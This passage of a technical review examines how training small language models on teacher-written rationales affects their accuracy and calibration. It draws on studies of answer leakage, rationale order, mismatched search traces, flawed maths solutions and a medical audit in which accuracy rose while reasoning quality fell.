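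- **Useful fragments.** A rationale with one false sentence may have five true ones.

### Leakage

The oldest worry is that rationales leak the answer. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) examined crowdworkers' explanations for CommonsenseQA, including those collected by Rajani and colleagues. They sorted 1,221 of Rajani's explanations by whether each gave away the answer and whether it added background knowledge. About 45% gave away the answer and added no knowledge, such as "discount shop retail shop" for a question about where to find a cheap book. Only 5% added knowledge without giving away the answer.

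The researchers then fine-tuned T5-base, the small model that answers the questions in PINTO, with these explanations as part of its input. It scored 96.3% on questions whose explanations leaked the answer without giving background knowledge, and 58.0% on questions whose explanations did neither. A T5-base trained and tested on questions alone scored 57.0% overall. Background knowledge without leakage also seemed to help, since the model scored 71.2% on those questions, but there were only 59 of them.

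The model had learned to look for the answer in the explanation. When Sun and colleagues removed the explanations at test time, it scored 48.2%, about nine points below the model that was never given any. After training on a second, more detailed set of explanations, it scored only 38.1% without them.

Leakage can therefore account for high scores in experiments that supply explanations during the test, such as those by Rajani and colleagues, but it can't directly raise the score of a student that is given only the test question.

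Justifying every option can also leak the answer more subtly, through the order of the justifications. In the more detailed set, every explanation began with the correct option and then dealt with the others. A T5-base model trained on 5% of these explanations scored 93.9% when the test explanations kept that order and 76.7% when the researchers shuffled the sentences. A developer who always puts the correct option's justification first would give a model the same shortcut.

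### Shuffled rationales still help, if they come after the answer

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, investigated what makes a rationale helpful to a student. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written step-by-step reasoning.) The teacher, an open model with 7 billion parameters called Mistral-7B-Instruct, was given each question with its correct answer and wrote a rationale. The students were the small models GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, and QuaRel, which has two-option questions about physical comparisons, such as whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster.

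The researchers put the rationale before or after the answer in the training target, and either kept the rationale's words in order or shuffled them. The table gives GPT-2's percentage of correct answers.

| Training target | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.11 | 60.20 | 59.05 |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.20 | 69.71 | 66.27 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.56 | 41.64 | 32.88 |
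| Answer, then rationale | 70.92 | 70.26 | 71.04 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.56 | 70.15 | 70.56 |

When the rationale came before the answer, shuffling lowered GPT-2's score far below what it reached with no rationales. On QuaRel it scored below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because it often failed to produce a usable answer. When the answer came first, shuffling lowered GPT-2's score by less than a point and a half. The other two students showed the same pattern, and the largest drop for any student with the answer first was three points.

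A language model writes from left to right, and each word depends on the words before it. A student trained to write the rationale first has to produce one during the test and base its answer on it, even if it has learned to write jumbled words. A student trained to answer first finishes its answer before it starts the rationale, and the program can stop it there. The rationale can't affect that answer, so the whole benefit must come from changes that training made to the student's parameters.

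In the notation used earlier, the objective for an answer-first target is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) + \log \pi(r \mid x, y)\right]$$

The first loss term is ordinary label-only fine-tuning. The second trains the same parameters to predict the words of the explanation. To predict that "strength" will appear in an explanation of the baseball question, the student needs some internal link between pitching, bodybuilders and strength, which presumably also helps it choose the bodybuilder. Shuffled explanations could still train this link because they still contain the word "strength".

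Wadhwa and colleagues checked this idea by testing whether other kinds of added text would work as well as rationales. To see whether extra steps of computation were enough, they replaced the rationale with meaningless filler tokens before the answer. About eleven of them helped GPT-2 somewhat, but adding more stopped helping and eventually did harm, and filler never matched real rationales. They also tried adding the 15 words closest in meaning to the answer, and GPT-2 scored 63.81% on CommonsenseQA, hardly better than with no rationale.

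The words that helped were those connecting a particular question to its answer. The researchers estimated how strongly each rationale token influenced the answer of a GPT-2 trained to write rationales first, and kept the top 15 out of an average of 36. Training with these tokens placed after the answer gave 71.30% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, slightly more than training with full rationales, and shuffling the tokens gave 71.24%. Words picked by people were less effective, giving GPT-2 67.06% on QuaRel, compared with 71.04% for full rationales.

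This is good evidence for the extra-signal explanation, at least for small student models and everyday questions. I am less confident in the comparison between the two intact orders, which may not be a fair test of reasoning before answering.

The rationale printed for the baseball question starts with "The answer is B because", so a student model that copied this pattern would give an answer before any reason, even if the rationale came before the final answer in its output.

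Wadhwa and colleagues also trained on shuffled rationales, not false ones, but their result suggests why false claims might do little harm to a score. The false sentence about thalassaemia trait in the earlier example would be true with "typically" in place of "never". If a student doesn't need all forty words in order, one wrong word among them probably makes little difference to which option it chooses, though it could greatly affect what the student later writes about thalassaemia.

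### Training on the justification alone

In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) took the answer-first idea further. They first tried it without training, telling models to state the answer immediately and then justify it. Across 13 models and nine benchmarks, this beat a plain request for the answer in 84.62% of cases. The justification came too late to affect the answer, so the instruction itself must have changed how the models answered.

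They then fine-tuned ten open models on about 3,500 mathematics problems. Each example contained the question, the correct answer and a justification, but the training objective counted only the justification, which is the second term in the formula above. The tuned models beat plain answering in 91.11% of cases and the instruction alone in 73.33%. Answers improved even though training never directly rewarded a correct one. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model about to justify its answer already computes some of what the justification will need while choosing the answer.

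The experiment also gives evidence about closeness. The researchers compared justifications from three sources for one model, Mistral-Small, which has 24 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of many subjects.

| Mistral-Small | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answering, no tuning | 37.75 | 53.33 |
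| Told to justify, no tuning | 40.22 | 54.43 |
| Tuned on a stronger model's justifications | 36.40 | 54.00 |
| Tuned on the same, reworded by Mistral-Small | 38.43 | 54.03 |
| Tuned on its own justifications | 45.17 | 54.53 |

On GPQA, the model improved most when trained on its own justifications, while the stronger model's justifications made it slightly less accurate than plain answering. The source of the justifications made little difference on MMLU-Pro. It also made little difference on two other benchmarks, where the three tuned versions scored within about a point of each other. The evidence here that justifications work better when they are close to the model's own writing therefore depends heavily on one benchmark and one model.

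The headline gains also need careful reading because many are relative gains on very low scores. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rose from 4.43% to 10.70% on one set of competition problems, a relative gain of more than 140%. On MMLU-Pro, tuning changed each model's score by less than a point compared with the instruction alone, and only four of the ten models improved. Sin and colleagues think the method helps less on tasks that rely on recall than on tasks with many steps. If so, it may help less on medical exams, which require a lot of recall.

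The researchers removed justifications that revealed the answer too early or were shorter than about 20 words, but nobody checked whether the justifications were true. Some of the problems came from mathematical olympiads, and the smallest model had 4 billion parameters, so it very likely wrote some bad proofs of correct answers and then learned from them. The experiment can't show whether those proofs helped the model, harmed it or had no effect.

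### Reasoning about the wrong maze

Mazes allow a much stricter test, because a program can check every step. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The models started from random parameters, so they had no knowledge from earlier training.

The "rationales" were records of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always picks the cell with the lowest value of

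$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to cell n, and h(n) is an estimate of the number remaining. The record, or trace, lists each cell as the algorithm finds it and finishes with it. One group of students learned from 500,000 mazes with their correct traces and solutions. Another learned from the same mazes and solutions, but with each trace taken from a different maze. A third saw only solutions.

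All the students in the table trained on mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm. The columns show the percentage of mazes they solved from that algorithm and from three other generating methods.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

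Training on traces from the wrong maze helped about as much as training on the right ones, and both were far better than training on no traces. The students in the last row never wrote a trace that was valid for the maze they were given. In a second experiment, with cave-like mazes, students trained on mismatched traces solved 89.1% of mazes of the kind they had trained on, compared with 56.2% for those trained on correct traces.

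With a smaller training set, swapping a few of the traces lowered accuracy, but swapping more raised it again, until training on fully swapped traces gave accuracy as high as training on correct ones, or higher. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning. A student model trained only on irrelevant traces can learn to ignore them, but one trained on a mixture can't distinguish which traces are relevant.

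The researchers also trained the student models further with a method that rewards correct solutions and ignores the traces. In the models that had learned from correct traces of cave-like mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, even as the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

This is strong evidence that a trace can help without being about the problem it is paired with, but the trace may still contain useful fragments. A trace from another maze shows how cells connect and how distances add up, which is the same in every maze. The medical equivalent is pairing the anaemia question with a sound explanation of a broken hip, which is irrelevant but teaches nothing false. A maze also contains everything needed to solve it, whereas the anaemia question doesn't mention what thalassaemia trait does to ferritin. A student must have learned that elsewhere, possibly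 from a rationale.

### Wrong numbers and broken order

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that already knew a great deal, on 4,618 long solutions to mathematics problems written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. The solutions include attempts that run into a problem, followed by backtracking and a different approach. The researchers then damaged the solutions in various ways and trained a fresh copy of the original model on each version. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

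| Training solutions | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the model before fine-tuning) | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |
| All reasoning steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

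Training on solutions that all ended in wrong answers still produced about two-thirds of the full gain, but shuffling the steps eliminated the gain. This supports the explanation that the form of the rationales raises accuracy. It is also consistent with what Wadhwa and colleagues found, because the reasoning here comes before the answer and the student model has to follow its own steps.

Two differences may explain why reasoning from other problems helped in the maze experiment but not in the last row. Each mismatched maze trace was a complete, orderly search, while Li and colleagues stitched together steps from many different problems, and their student wrote things like "Case 2" with no Case 1. Their student could also solve over half the problems before this training, so its accuracy had further to fall.

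The small differences in the table are weak evidence. One of the four benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, and three of those problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost by training on wrong answers. The large differences are more convincing. Li and colleagues seem to have become a little more cautious. The first version of their paper had the subtitle "Structure, not content, is what matters!", which they dropped when they published it at a conference later that year.

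The digit experiment doesn't prove that a student can learn from nonsense, because the correct digit is still by far the best guess when 70% of digits are replaced. Suppose the correct digit at some point is 4, and the program picks each replacement at random from 0 to 9. The 4 stays in place 30% of the time and is replaced by another 4 in a further 7% of cases, so it appears 37% of the time, while each of the other nine digits appears only 7% of the time. The student could also do arithmetic before this training. When the program replaces every digit, each one, including the 4, appears 10% of the time, and the score falls to 2.7%.

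False medical claims aren't random in this way. A teacher model that has wrongly learned that ferritin falls in chronic disease is likely to repeat the error, so the false claim could be the one that appears most often in the student's training data.

This kind of form also can't explain the gains from short medical rationales, such as the 100-word ones that GPT-4 wrote for MMedBench, because those don't try an approach and then abandon it. In the same study, training on short mathematics solutions lowered the student's score on the MATH-500 benchmark from 84.8% to 70.4%.

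### Familiar wording or useful fragments?

Training on a model's wrong solution may help because its wording is familiar to the model being trained, or because much of the solution is right. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tried to separate these explanations. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT, an open model from Google, solve training problems many times, and sorted its solutions by whether the final answer was correct. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the solutions with correct answers, the ones with wrong answers, or solutions written by people.

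On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on human solutions, 38% after training on the model's solutions with correct answers, and 40% after training on its solutions with wrong answers. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 39%, 58% and 59%, respectively. Each training set had only 594 solutions. On a set of programming tasks, all three students again scored higher after training on wrong solutions than on human ones, but they scored highest after training on correct solutions.

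The advantage of correct answers was much larger on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target number using each of a few given numbers once. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones. A Countdown solution needs an exact sequence of operations, so a model may learn less from a nearly correct one.

To test closeness, the researchers had the 27-billion-parameter model paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. On the harder MATH problems, training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%, higher than with any other training set. But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the base model than the originals. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, fell from 3.996 to 3.873. It is unclear whether such a small change produced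 the seven-point gain, and rewording may also have made the steps clearer.

To test the role of errors, they had the same large model write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with its solutions that reached the correct answer. The table gives Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH and its loss at the start of training. A lower starting loss means the text was already more predictable to the student model.

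| Training solutions | Score (%) | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 17 | 0.86 |
| Model-written, correct answers | 23 | 0.57 |
| Model-written, wrong answers | 19 | 0.58 |
| 25% thoroughly flawed | 18 | 0.55 |
| 50% thoroughly flawed | 14 | 0.59 |
| 75% thoroughly flawed | 12 | 0.58 |
| 100% thoroughly flawed | 8 | 0.59 |

The starting loss is almost the same for all the model-written solutions, but the score falls from 23% to 8%. Familiar wording alone can't be enough, because the flawed solutions had it too but lacked correct steps.

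Chandra and colleagues read ten ordinary wrong-answer solutions and judged that six had only minor problems. Of ten correct-answer solutions from the same model, four were fundamentally flawed. One of these counted the ways to choose four courses from six, including English and at least one mathematics course. It counted some cases twice and left others out, but the errors cancelled, giving the correct total of 9. A filter that checks only the final answer would have kept this solution and discarded the six that were nearly correct.

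Some of these scores are probably a bit too high, because the researchers reported each student's best result from any point in training. With 500 test problems, the difference between 17% and 19% could also be due to chance. The steady fall in the last four rows is harder to explain by chance or by this way of reporting.

Closeness may still matter among correct solutions. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives a student the beginning of a correct solution and measures how often it can finish the problem, because a particular student may be unable to use a given correct solution. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) selects correct solutions whose first corrective steps the student could more easily produce itself. Combining this selection with corrections tailored to each student's typical mistakes gave two students higher average accuracy in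 mathematics than the other methods tested.

### A false rule can cost less than the rationale gains

The thoroughly flawed solutions are the closest thing in these experiments to fluent false explanations, and training on them lowered accuracy. But they also ended in wrong answers, so the student learned those along with the bad reasoning. A medical rationale written to fit the answer key ends in the right answer and usually contains much correct medicine. The extra signal and the correct fragments can both raise accuracy, even as the student also learns the false claim.

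An invented example shows how this could raise an exam score. Suppose an exam has 100 questions about anaemia, of which 30 depend on what ferritin means and five depend on knowing that thalassaemia trait makes red cells small. A student trained on rationales like the one about the tired patient improves from 60% to 80% on the first group, a gain of six correct answers. It has also learned the false rule about thalassaemia, so it drops from 60% to 20% on the second group, a loss of two, but its total score still rises by four points.

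A direct test would train three students on the same medical questions and answers: one with accurate rationales, one with the same rationales but a single claim reversed in each, and one with no rationales. None of the experiments described here made that comparison. However, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that, as in the example, distillation raised a student's accuracy on the medical benchmark MedQA while the steps in its written reasoning became less accurate.

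## What does training on rationales do to calibration?

An exam score doesn't show a reader which answers to trust. A developer can help by attaching a confidence to each answer. The confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence turn out to be correct. Write y for the correct answer, ŷ for the answer the model chose and p̂ for its confidence. Perfect calibration then means:

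$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

No finite test can check this at every value of p. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is the expected calibration error (ECE):

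$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\Big|\text{Acc}(B_m) - \text{Conf}(B_m)\Big|$$

Here B_m is the set of answers in bin m, M is the number of bins and N is the total number of answers. Lower values are better.

Suppose a model answers twenty questions. Its confidence is 0.9 in ten of its answers, and seven of those are right. Its confidence is 0.6 in the other ten, and six of those are right.

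$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.7 - 0.9| + \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.6 - 0.6| = 0.10$$

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidences are useful. This model got 13 of 20 questions right, so it could have reached an ECE of zero by giving every answer a confidence of 0.65, but that wouldn't help anyone find the seven mistakes. Many researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Constant confidence scores 0.5, the same as random numbers, and perfect separation of correct and wrong answers scores 1. The model in the example scores about 0.55, slightly better than constant confidence, even though its ECE is worse.

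### Eighteen tasks, with and without rationales

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, measured accuracy and ECE on 18 tasks, including mathematics, everyday knowledge, sentiment, news topics and paraphrase. They used GPT-3.5 with answer filtering to collect 20,000 training examples per task. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on the rationales and answers, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on answers alone. At test time they used self-consistency, sampling ten responses per question and choosing the most common answer. Its share of the ten was its confidence.

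Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks when the training data included rationales. It rose by more than 40 percentage points on all four mathematics tasks, and also rose on two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. On 12 tasks, calibration was better than after label-only fine-tuning. The table gives the ECE for two of the five tasks on which calibration improved most, and the average for all five.

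| LLaMA-2-7B | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, answering directly | 0.180 | 0.057 | 0.122 |
| Before fine-tuning, writing a rationale first | 0.082 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| After label-only fine-tuning | 0.581 | 0.313 | 0.506 |
| After fine-tuning with rationales | 0.037 | 0.096 | 0.059 |

Most of the calibration benefit of training on rationales came from avoiding the harm that label-only fine-tuning did. The original model was fairly well calibrated, and training on bare answers made it badly overconfident. When the original model wrote a rationale before answering, its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.105. Fine-tuning with rationales lowered this only to 0.059, and most of that drop came from a single task, MultiArith.

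The accuracy losses are surprising because the rationales had passed an answer filter. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate 360 of them, and it rated all but one helpful for reaching the answer, though "helpful" is a looser standard than "true". To find the cause of the losses, they replaced the rationales for three tasks with meaningless filler of about the same length. Accuracy returned to roughly the level of label-only fine-tuning, so the losses came from the content of the rationales rather than the extra length.

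A review of 100 questions that the rationale-trained model got wrong and the label-only model got right found that the rationale was illogical in 57 cases, missed the point in 18, and did little more than repeat the question in 23. One question asks who wakes up late, given that Jeffrey always stays up later than Hunter to watch TV. The rationale-trained model wrote that Jeffrey stays up because "the other person wakes up late", and chose Hunter instead of Jeffrey. On a question like this, writing an explanation gives a small model an extra chance to make a mistake.

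### Why calibration and accuracy moved together

Across the 18 tasks, the change in calibration closely followed the change in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.968. The fitted line is:

$$\Delta\text{ECE} = 0.748\,\Delta\text{Acc} + 0.046$$

Both changes are from label-only training to training with rationales, and a positive ΔECE means that calibration error fell. The line crosses zero where accuracy drops by about six points, so a model could lose a little accuracy on a task and still be better calibrated. This happened on at least five of the 18 tasks.

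Zhu and colleagues attribute the correlation to task difficulty, on the view that rationales help most, in both respects, on hard tasks. They tried three measures of difficulty:

- The average length of GPT-3.5's rationales for a task had almost no relation to the gain in accuracy (a correlation of 0.001).
- The average length of rationales from LLaMA-2 before fine-tuning had a fairly strong one (0.706).
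- The accuracy of the label-only model had the strongest (0.930), with larger gains where that accuracy was low.

The third result is partly built in. The gain is the difference between the two models' accuracies, so a task on which the label-only model scores 20% has far more room for a gain than one on which it scores 95%. The correlation between accuracy and ECE is partly built in too. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy:

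$$\text{ECE} = \overline{\text{Conf}} - \text{Acc}$$

If confidence stays the same, each point of accuracy gained lowers the ECE by a point. The mathematics tasks also lie far from most of the others on the plot, and a few distant points alone can produce a high correlation. Difficulty may still matter, but the correlation of 0.968 is weaker evidence for that than it appears.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on six tasks with Qwen-7B, the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B and the larger LLaMA-2-13B, and rationales again lowered accuracy on some tasks and raised it on others. This general pattern also held when they used newer teachers (GPT-4o-mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1), tried other prompts, or trained on several tasks at once. Searching for better training settings reduced the accuracy loss on one paraphrase task from 9.2 points to 4.7.

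### Where the uncertainty goes

Label-only training can make a model overconfident because the training loss keeps falling after the model has learned the right answer. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts its loss from 0.105 to 0.010, even though the chosen option is the same. Zhu and colleagues hypothesize that a rationale limits this overconfidence because the model must also predict a long stretch of text and can't reduce its loss just by raising the probability of one answer letter.

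The way they measured confidence probably matters as well. In the notation of the earlier sections, the probability that a student gives answer y after writing a rationale r is an average over all the rationales it might write:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

Suppose six of the student's ten sampled rationales for the tired patient support iron deficiency and four support anaemia of chronic disease. After each rationale, the student gives the option it supports a probability, P(y | x, r), close to 1. The uncertainty is in P(r | x), the probability of generating each rationale. Sampling ten rationales therefore gives the leading answer a confidence of 0.6, while the probability of the final letter after any one of them would give nearly 1.

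Zhu and colleagues cut single rationales off at successive points and sampled 100 answers from each. The probability of the final answer mostly fluctuated and then jumped at one point, rather than rising steadily as the reasoning went on.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared the two ways of measuring confidence in models that answer questions about images. The models wrote out reasoning before answering, with no change to their training. Reasoning made the probability of the answer's tokens a worse guide to accuracy in most settings, but it improved the calibration of agreement between samples in all 16 comparisons. For Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, reasoning raised the ECE on a set of visual maths problems from 0.397 to 0.513 when confidence was measured by token probability, and lowered it from 0.521 to 0.268 when confidence was measured by agreement. Anyone who claims that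 rationales improve calibration therefore needs to say how they measured confidence.

### Newer students

LLaMA-2 and the version of GPT-3.5 in the main experiment date from 2023. Newer tests are narrower, and their results are mixed. In the medical audit *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, distillation lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B, a 2025 student, from 0.096 to 0.034 on MedQA. *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025), on monitoring industrial equipment, found that leaving out the rationales lowered the performance of Llama 3.1 8B by 5.2% but slightly improved that of Ministral, a model of the same size. The fine-tuned students were also more likely to commit to a single option, including a wrong one.

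Cautious wording is an unreliable measure of a model's confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models fine-tuned on two million reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long reasoning before it answers. After fine-tuning, the models' own traces contained more hesitation, self-questioning and correction, but their internal confidence was no lower. In one comparison, a distilled student was more decisive and more confident than its teacher, although the two scored similarly overall on how well their wording matched their confidence. In the MedQA audit, the rate of hedging words also did not reveal that the students' reasoning had become less accurate.

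### Estimating confidence from explanations

Explanations can also help to measure confidence without any training. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, start from the idea that people are confident in an answer when it has a likely explanation and the other answers have none. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model to explain the question and then answer it. Repeat this five times, keep the explanations and throw away the answers.
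2. Give the model each explanation along with the question, and ask whether the explanation is correct given the question. The probability of "true" becomes the explanation's weight, ρ.
3. Put each explanation back in the prompt and record the probability that the model now gives to every option.
4. Average these probabilities, using the weights.

As a formula, with eₙ for the nth explanation:

$$\hat{p}(a \mid x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\rho_n}{\sum_k \rho_k}\; p(a \mid x, e_n)$$

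Suppose there are three explanations of the anaemia question. Two have a weight of 0.9 each, and both give iron deficiency a probability of 0.95. The third supports thalassaemia trait, has a weight of 0.3, and gives iron deficiency a probability of 0.10. Confidence in iron deficiency would be 0.67 with a plain average and 0.83 with the weighted average.

Becker and Soatto tested this on five sets of questions, including MedQA. With GPT-4 Turbo, the method's average AUROC was 0.859, against 0.801 for the best simpler method, agreement between sampled answers. On MedQA, a version with a step-by-step prompt reached 0.908, against 0.830. They used only 100 questions per set, and GPT-4 Turbo answered 82% of the MedQA questions correctly, so the MedQA figure depends on how the method ranked about 18 mistakes. The average ECE was no better than with sampled answers (0.139 against 0.137), and with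 GPT-3.5 it was worse.

In this method, the model writes whatever explanation it would write anyway, rather than one for each option, and the options are compared afterwards. In *Think Twice Before Trusting*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead had the model justify every option. They put all the justifications into one prompt and asked the model for its best guesses, with a probability for each. Because the order of the justifications affected the result, they shuffled them several times and averaged the results.

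With GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA, arguing for every option gave an ECE of 0.009 and an AUROC of 0.835, compared with 0.049 and 0.818 for agreement between step-by-step answers. When Li and colleagues replaced the justifications with the same number of ordinary explanations, the AUROC fell to 0.787, so arguing for every option helped. They think it counters a model's tendency to trust an answer because the model produced it.

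The method did less well elsewhere. With another model, GLM-4, it scored an AUROC of 0.725 on CommonsenseQA, well below the 0.831 for agreement between step-by-step answers. Becker and Soatto also built their own version from the published description and tested it with GPT-3.5. On MedQA it scored an AUROC of 0.581, not far above chance, and an ECE of 0.207. They were testing a rival method without its original code, and their CommonsenseQA score was also much lower than the published one, which they attributed mostly to a different choice of questions. Even so, the MedQA result is a reason for caution about using the method on medical exams.

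*Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts that ask the model for relevant facts, then for their sources, then for its reasoning, and finally for an answer. With GPT-3 on two sets of general questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.303 to 0.228. Seven other prompting methods, including step-by-step reasoning, left the model more overconfident than a plain question did.

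Under these prompts, the model was right 25% of the time when it added a doubt to its answer, such as a remark that the evidence was insufficient, and 67% of the time otherwise. Hedging was therefore a useful signal, but it appeared in only 8.8% of answers. Without the request for sources, the ECE rose to 0.284. The model wrote the facts and sources from memory, and the calibration benefit didn't depend on anyone checking them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such sources may be inaccurate.

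### When every option sounds right

Methods that compare explanations work only if the model can detect a difference between explanations for right and wrong answers. To test this, Becker and Soatto had GPT-3.5 explain why each candidate answer could be correct, including wrong candidates, and measured the probability the model assigned to each explanation. Explanations for right answers were slightly more probable on average, but the two groups overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart. Asking the model whether an explanation was "the most likely" one didn't separate them either. The question in step 2 of their method worked better. It gave low scores to a distinct group of explanations for wrong answers, but not to all of them.

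Calibration also depends on whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. When the model answered first and explained afterwards, its confidence estimates became worse on all five question sets. On MedQA, the ECE rose from 0.169 to 0.251. An explanation written after the answer is fixed is unlikely to reveal doubt about it.

In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) show how this one-sided support can inflate confidence. When a model has little information about a claim, merely presenting the claim can raise the model's confidence in it. In their example, a model with little information about an actor might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. On a set of trivia questions, the total confidence across competing answers tended to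 be higher for questions the model got wrong.

Their remedy is to generate alternative answers, have the model rate each one separately, and divide by the total. For a multiple-choice question, with sᵢ for the model's confidence in option i when it considers that option alone, the rule amounts to:

$$c_i = \frac{s_i}{\max\left(1,\ \sum_k s_k\right)}$$

Suppose a model gives iron deficiency a confidence of 0.9 and the other three options 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Dividing by the total of 2.0 gives a corrected confidence in iron deficiency of 0.45. Now suppose the model first reads an equally fluent justification for every option and rates all four at 0.9. The total is 3.6, so the confidence in each option falls from 0.9 to 0.25, the level of a guess. That is reasonable if the model can't tell the options apart, but far too low if it would in fact have picked iron deficiency 80% of the time.

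Wang and Stengel-Eskin reduce this problem by averaging the corrected figure with the share of sampled answers that agree. If all the samples said iron deficiency, the model's confidence in the second case would be about 0.63. Compared with the best alternative, their full method lowered the ECE by 0.077 on one set of trivia questions and 0.092 on another. Their method also did better with ten calls to the model than 100 sampled answers did.

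Training on persuasive justifications for every option could make these estimates less reliable, because the explanations of a student that learned to argue equally well for all four options would reveal less about which one is right. This is a prediction, since the experiments described here used models without such training.

A more recent method relies less on the current explanation. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, keep a record of a model's past answers, its stated confidence in each, and whether each was right. For a new question, a program finds the 50 past cases most similar in task and stated confidence, and calculates how often the model was right. If the model said 90% on similar questions but was right six times in ten, the program's figure is 60%, however convincing the new explanation is. The model then reads some of this record and states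 its confidence again, and the final estimate is the average of the program's figure and the model's new one.

Across four recent models, this method matched or beat the AUROC of ten sampled answers in 23 of 24 comparisons, with a much lower ECE and about a tenth of the compute for generation. But it needs graded answers. For medical questions, the grades would usually come from an exam key, so they would measure only how often the model chose the right option, not whether its reasons were sound.

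### What ECE leaves out

Like the vote in self-consistency, ECE does not use the text of the rationale. If someone added a false sentence to every explanation in the example with twenty answers, the ECE would still be 0.10.

This is why a student can become better calibrated while its explanations get worse, as in the MedQA audit. A confidence of 0.9 means that the chosen option is probably right. Rationales with three false claims out of seven might still end in the right option nine times out of ten, but a reader could easily take the 0.9 to cover the rationale as well.

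Researchers can attach confidence to individual claims instead. Wang and Stengel-Eskin split model-written biographies into separate claims and rated each claim against alternatives. This lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.055 compared with the best other method. Someone would have to mark every claim in a medical rationale as true or false to calculate claim-level ECE there.

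## In medicine, do the explanations improve along with the answers?

In the most detailed check of this question, the answers improved but the explanations got worse. For *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on a stronger model's medical rationales, then examined its written reasoning step by step on MedQA's English test questions. With a vote over 64 samples per question, its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, and its confidence became better calibrated. But the share of reasoning steps with a factual error rose from 30.6% to 50.3%.

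This was ordinary distillation. The teacher, a model from the DeepSeek-V3 family, reasoned to one answer per question rather than arguing for each option. Jiang and colleagues used answer filtering, so the student learned only from rationales that ended in the correct answer. They mention this filter only in an appendix about a different exam, and they don't say whether the teacher could see the answer key. The filter suggests that it couldn't, since a teacher with the key would seldom miss the answer, but some developers filter answers even when the teacher has the key, as Ferrazzi and colleagues did. If the teacher didn't have the key, the errors arose under the more cautious way of producing rationales.

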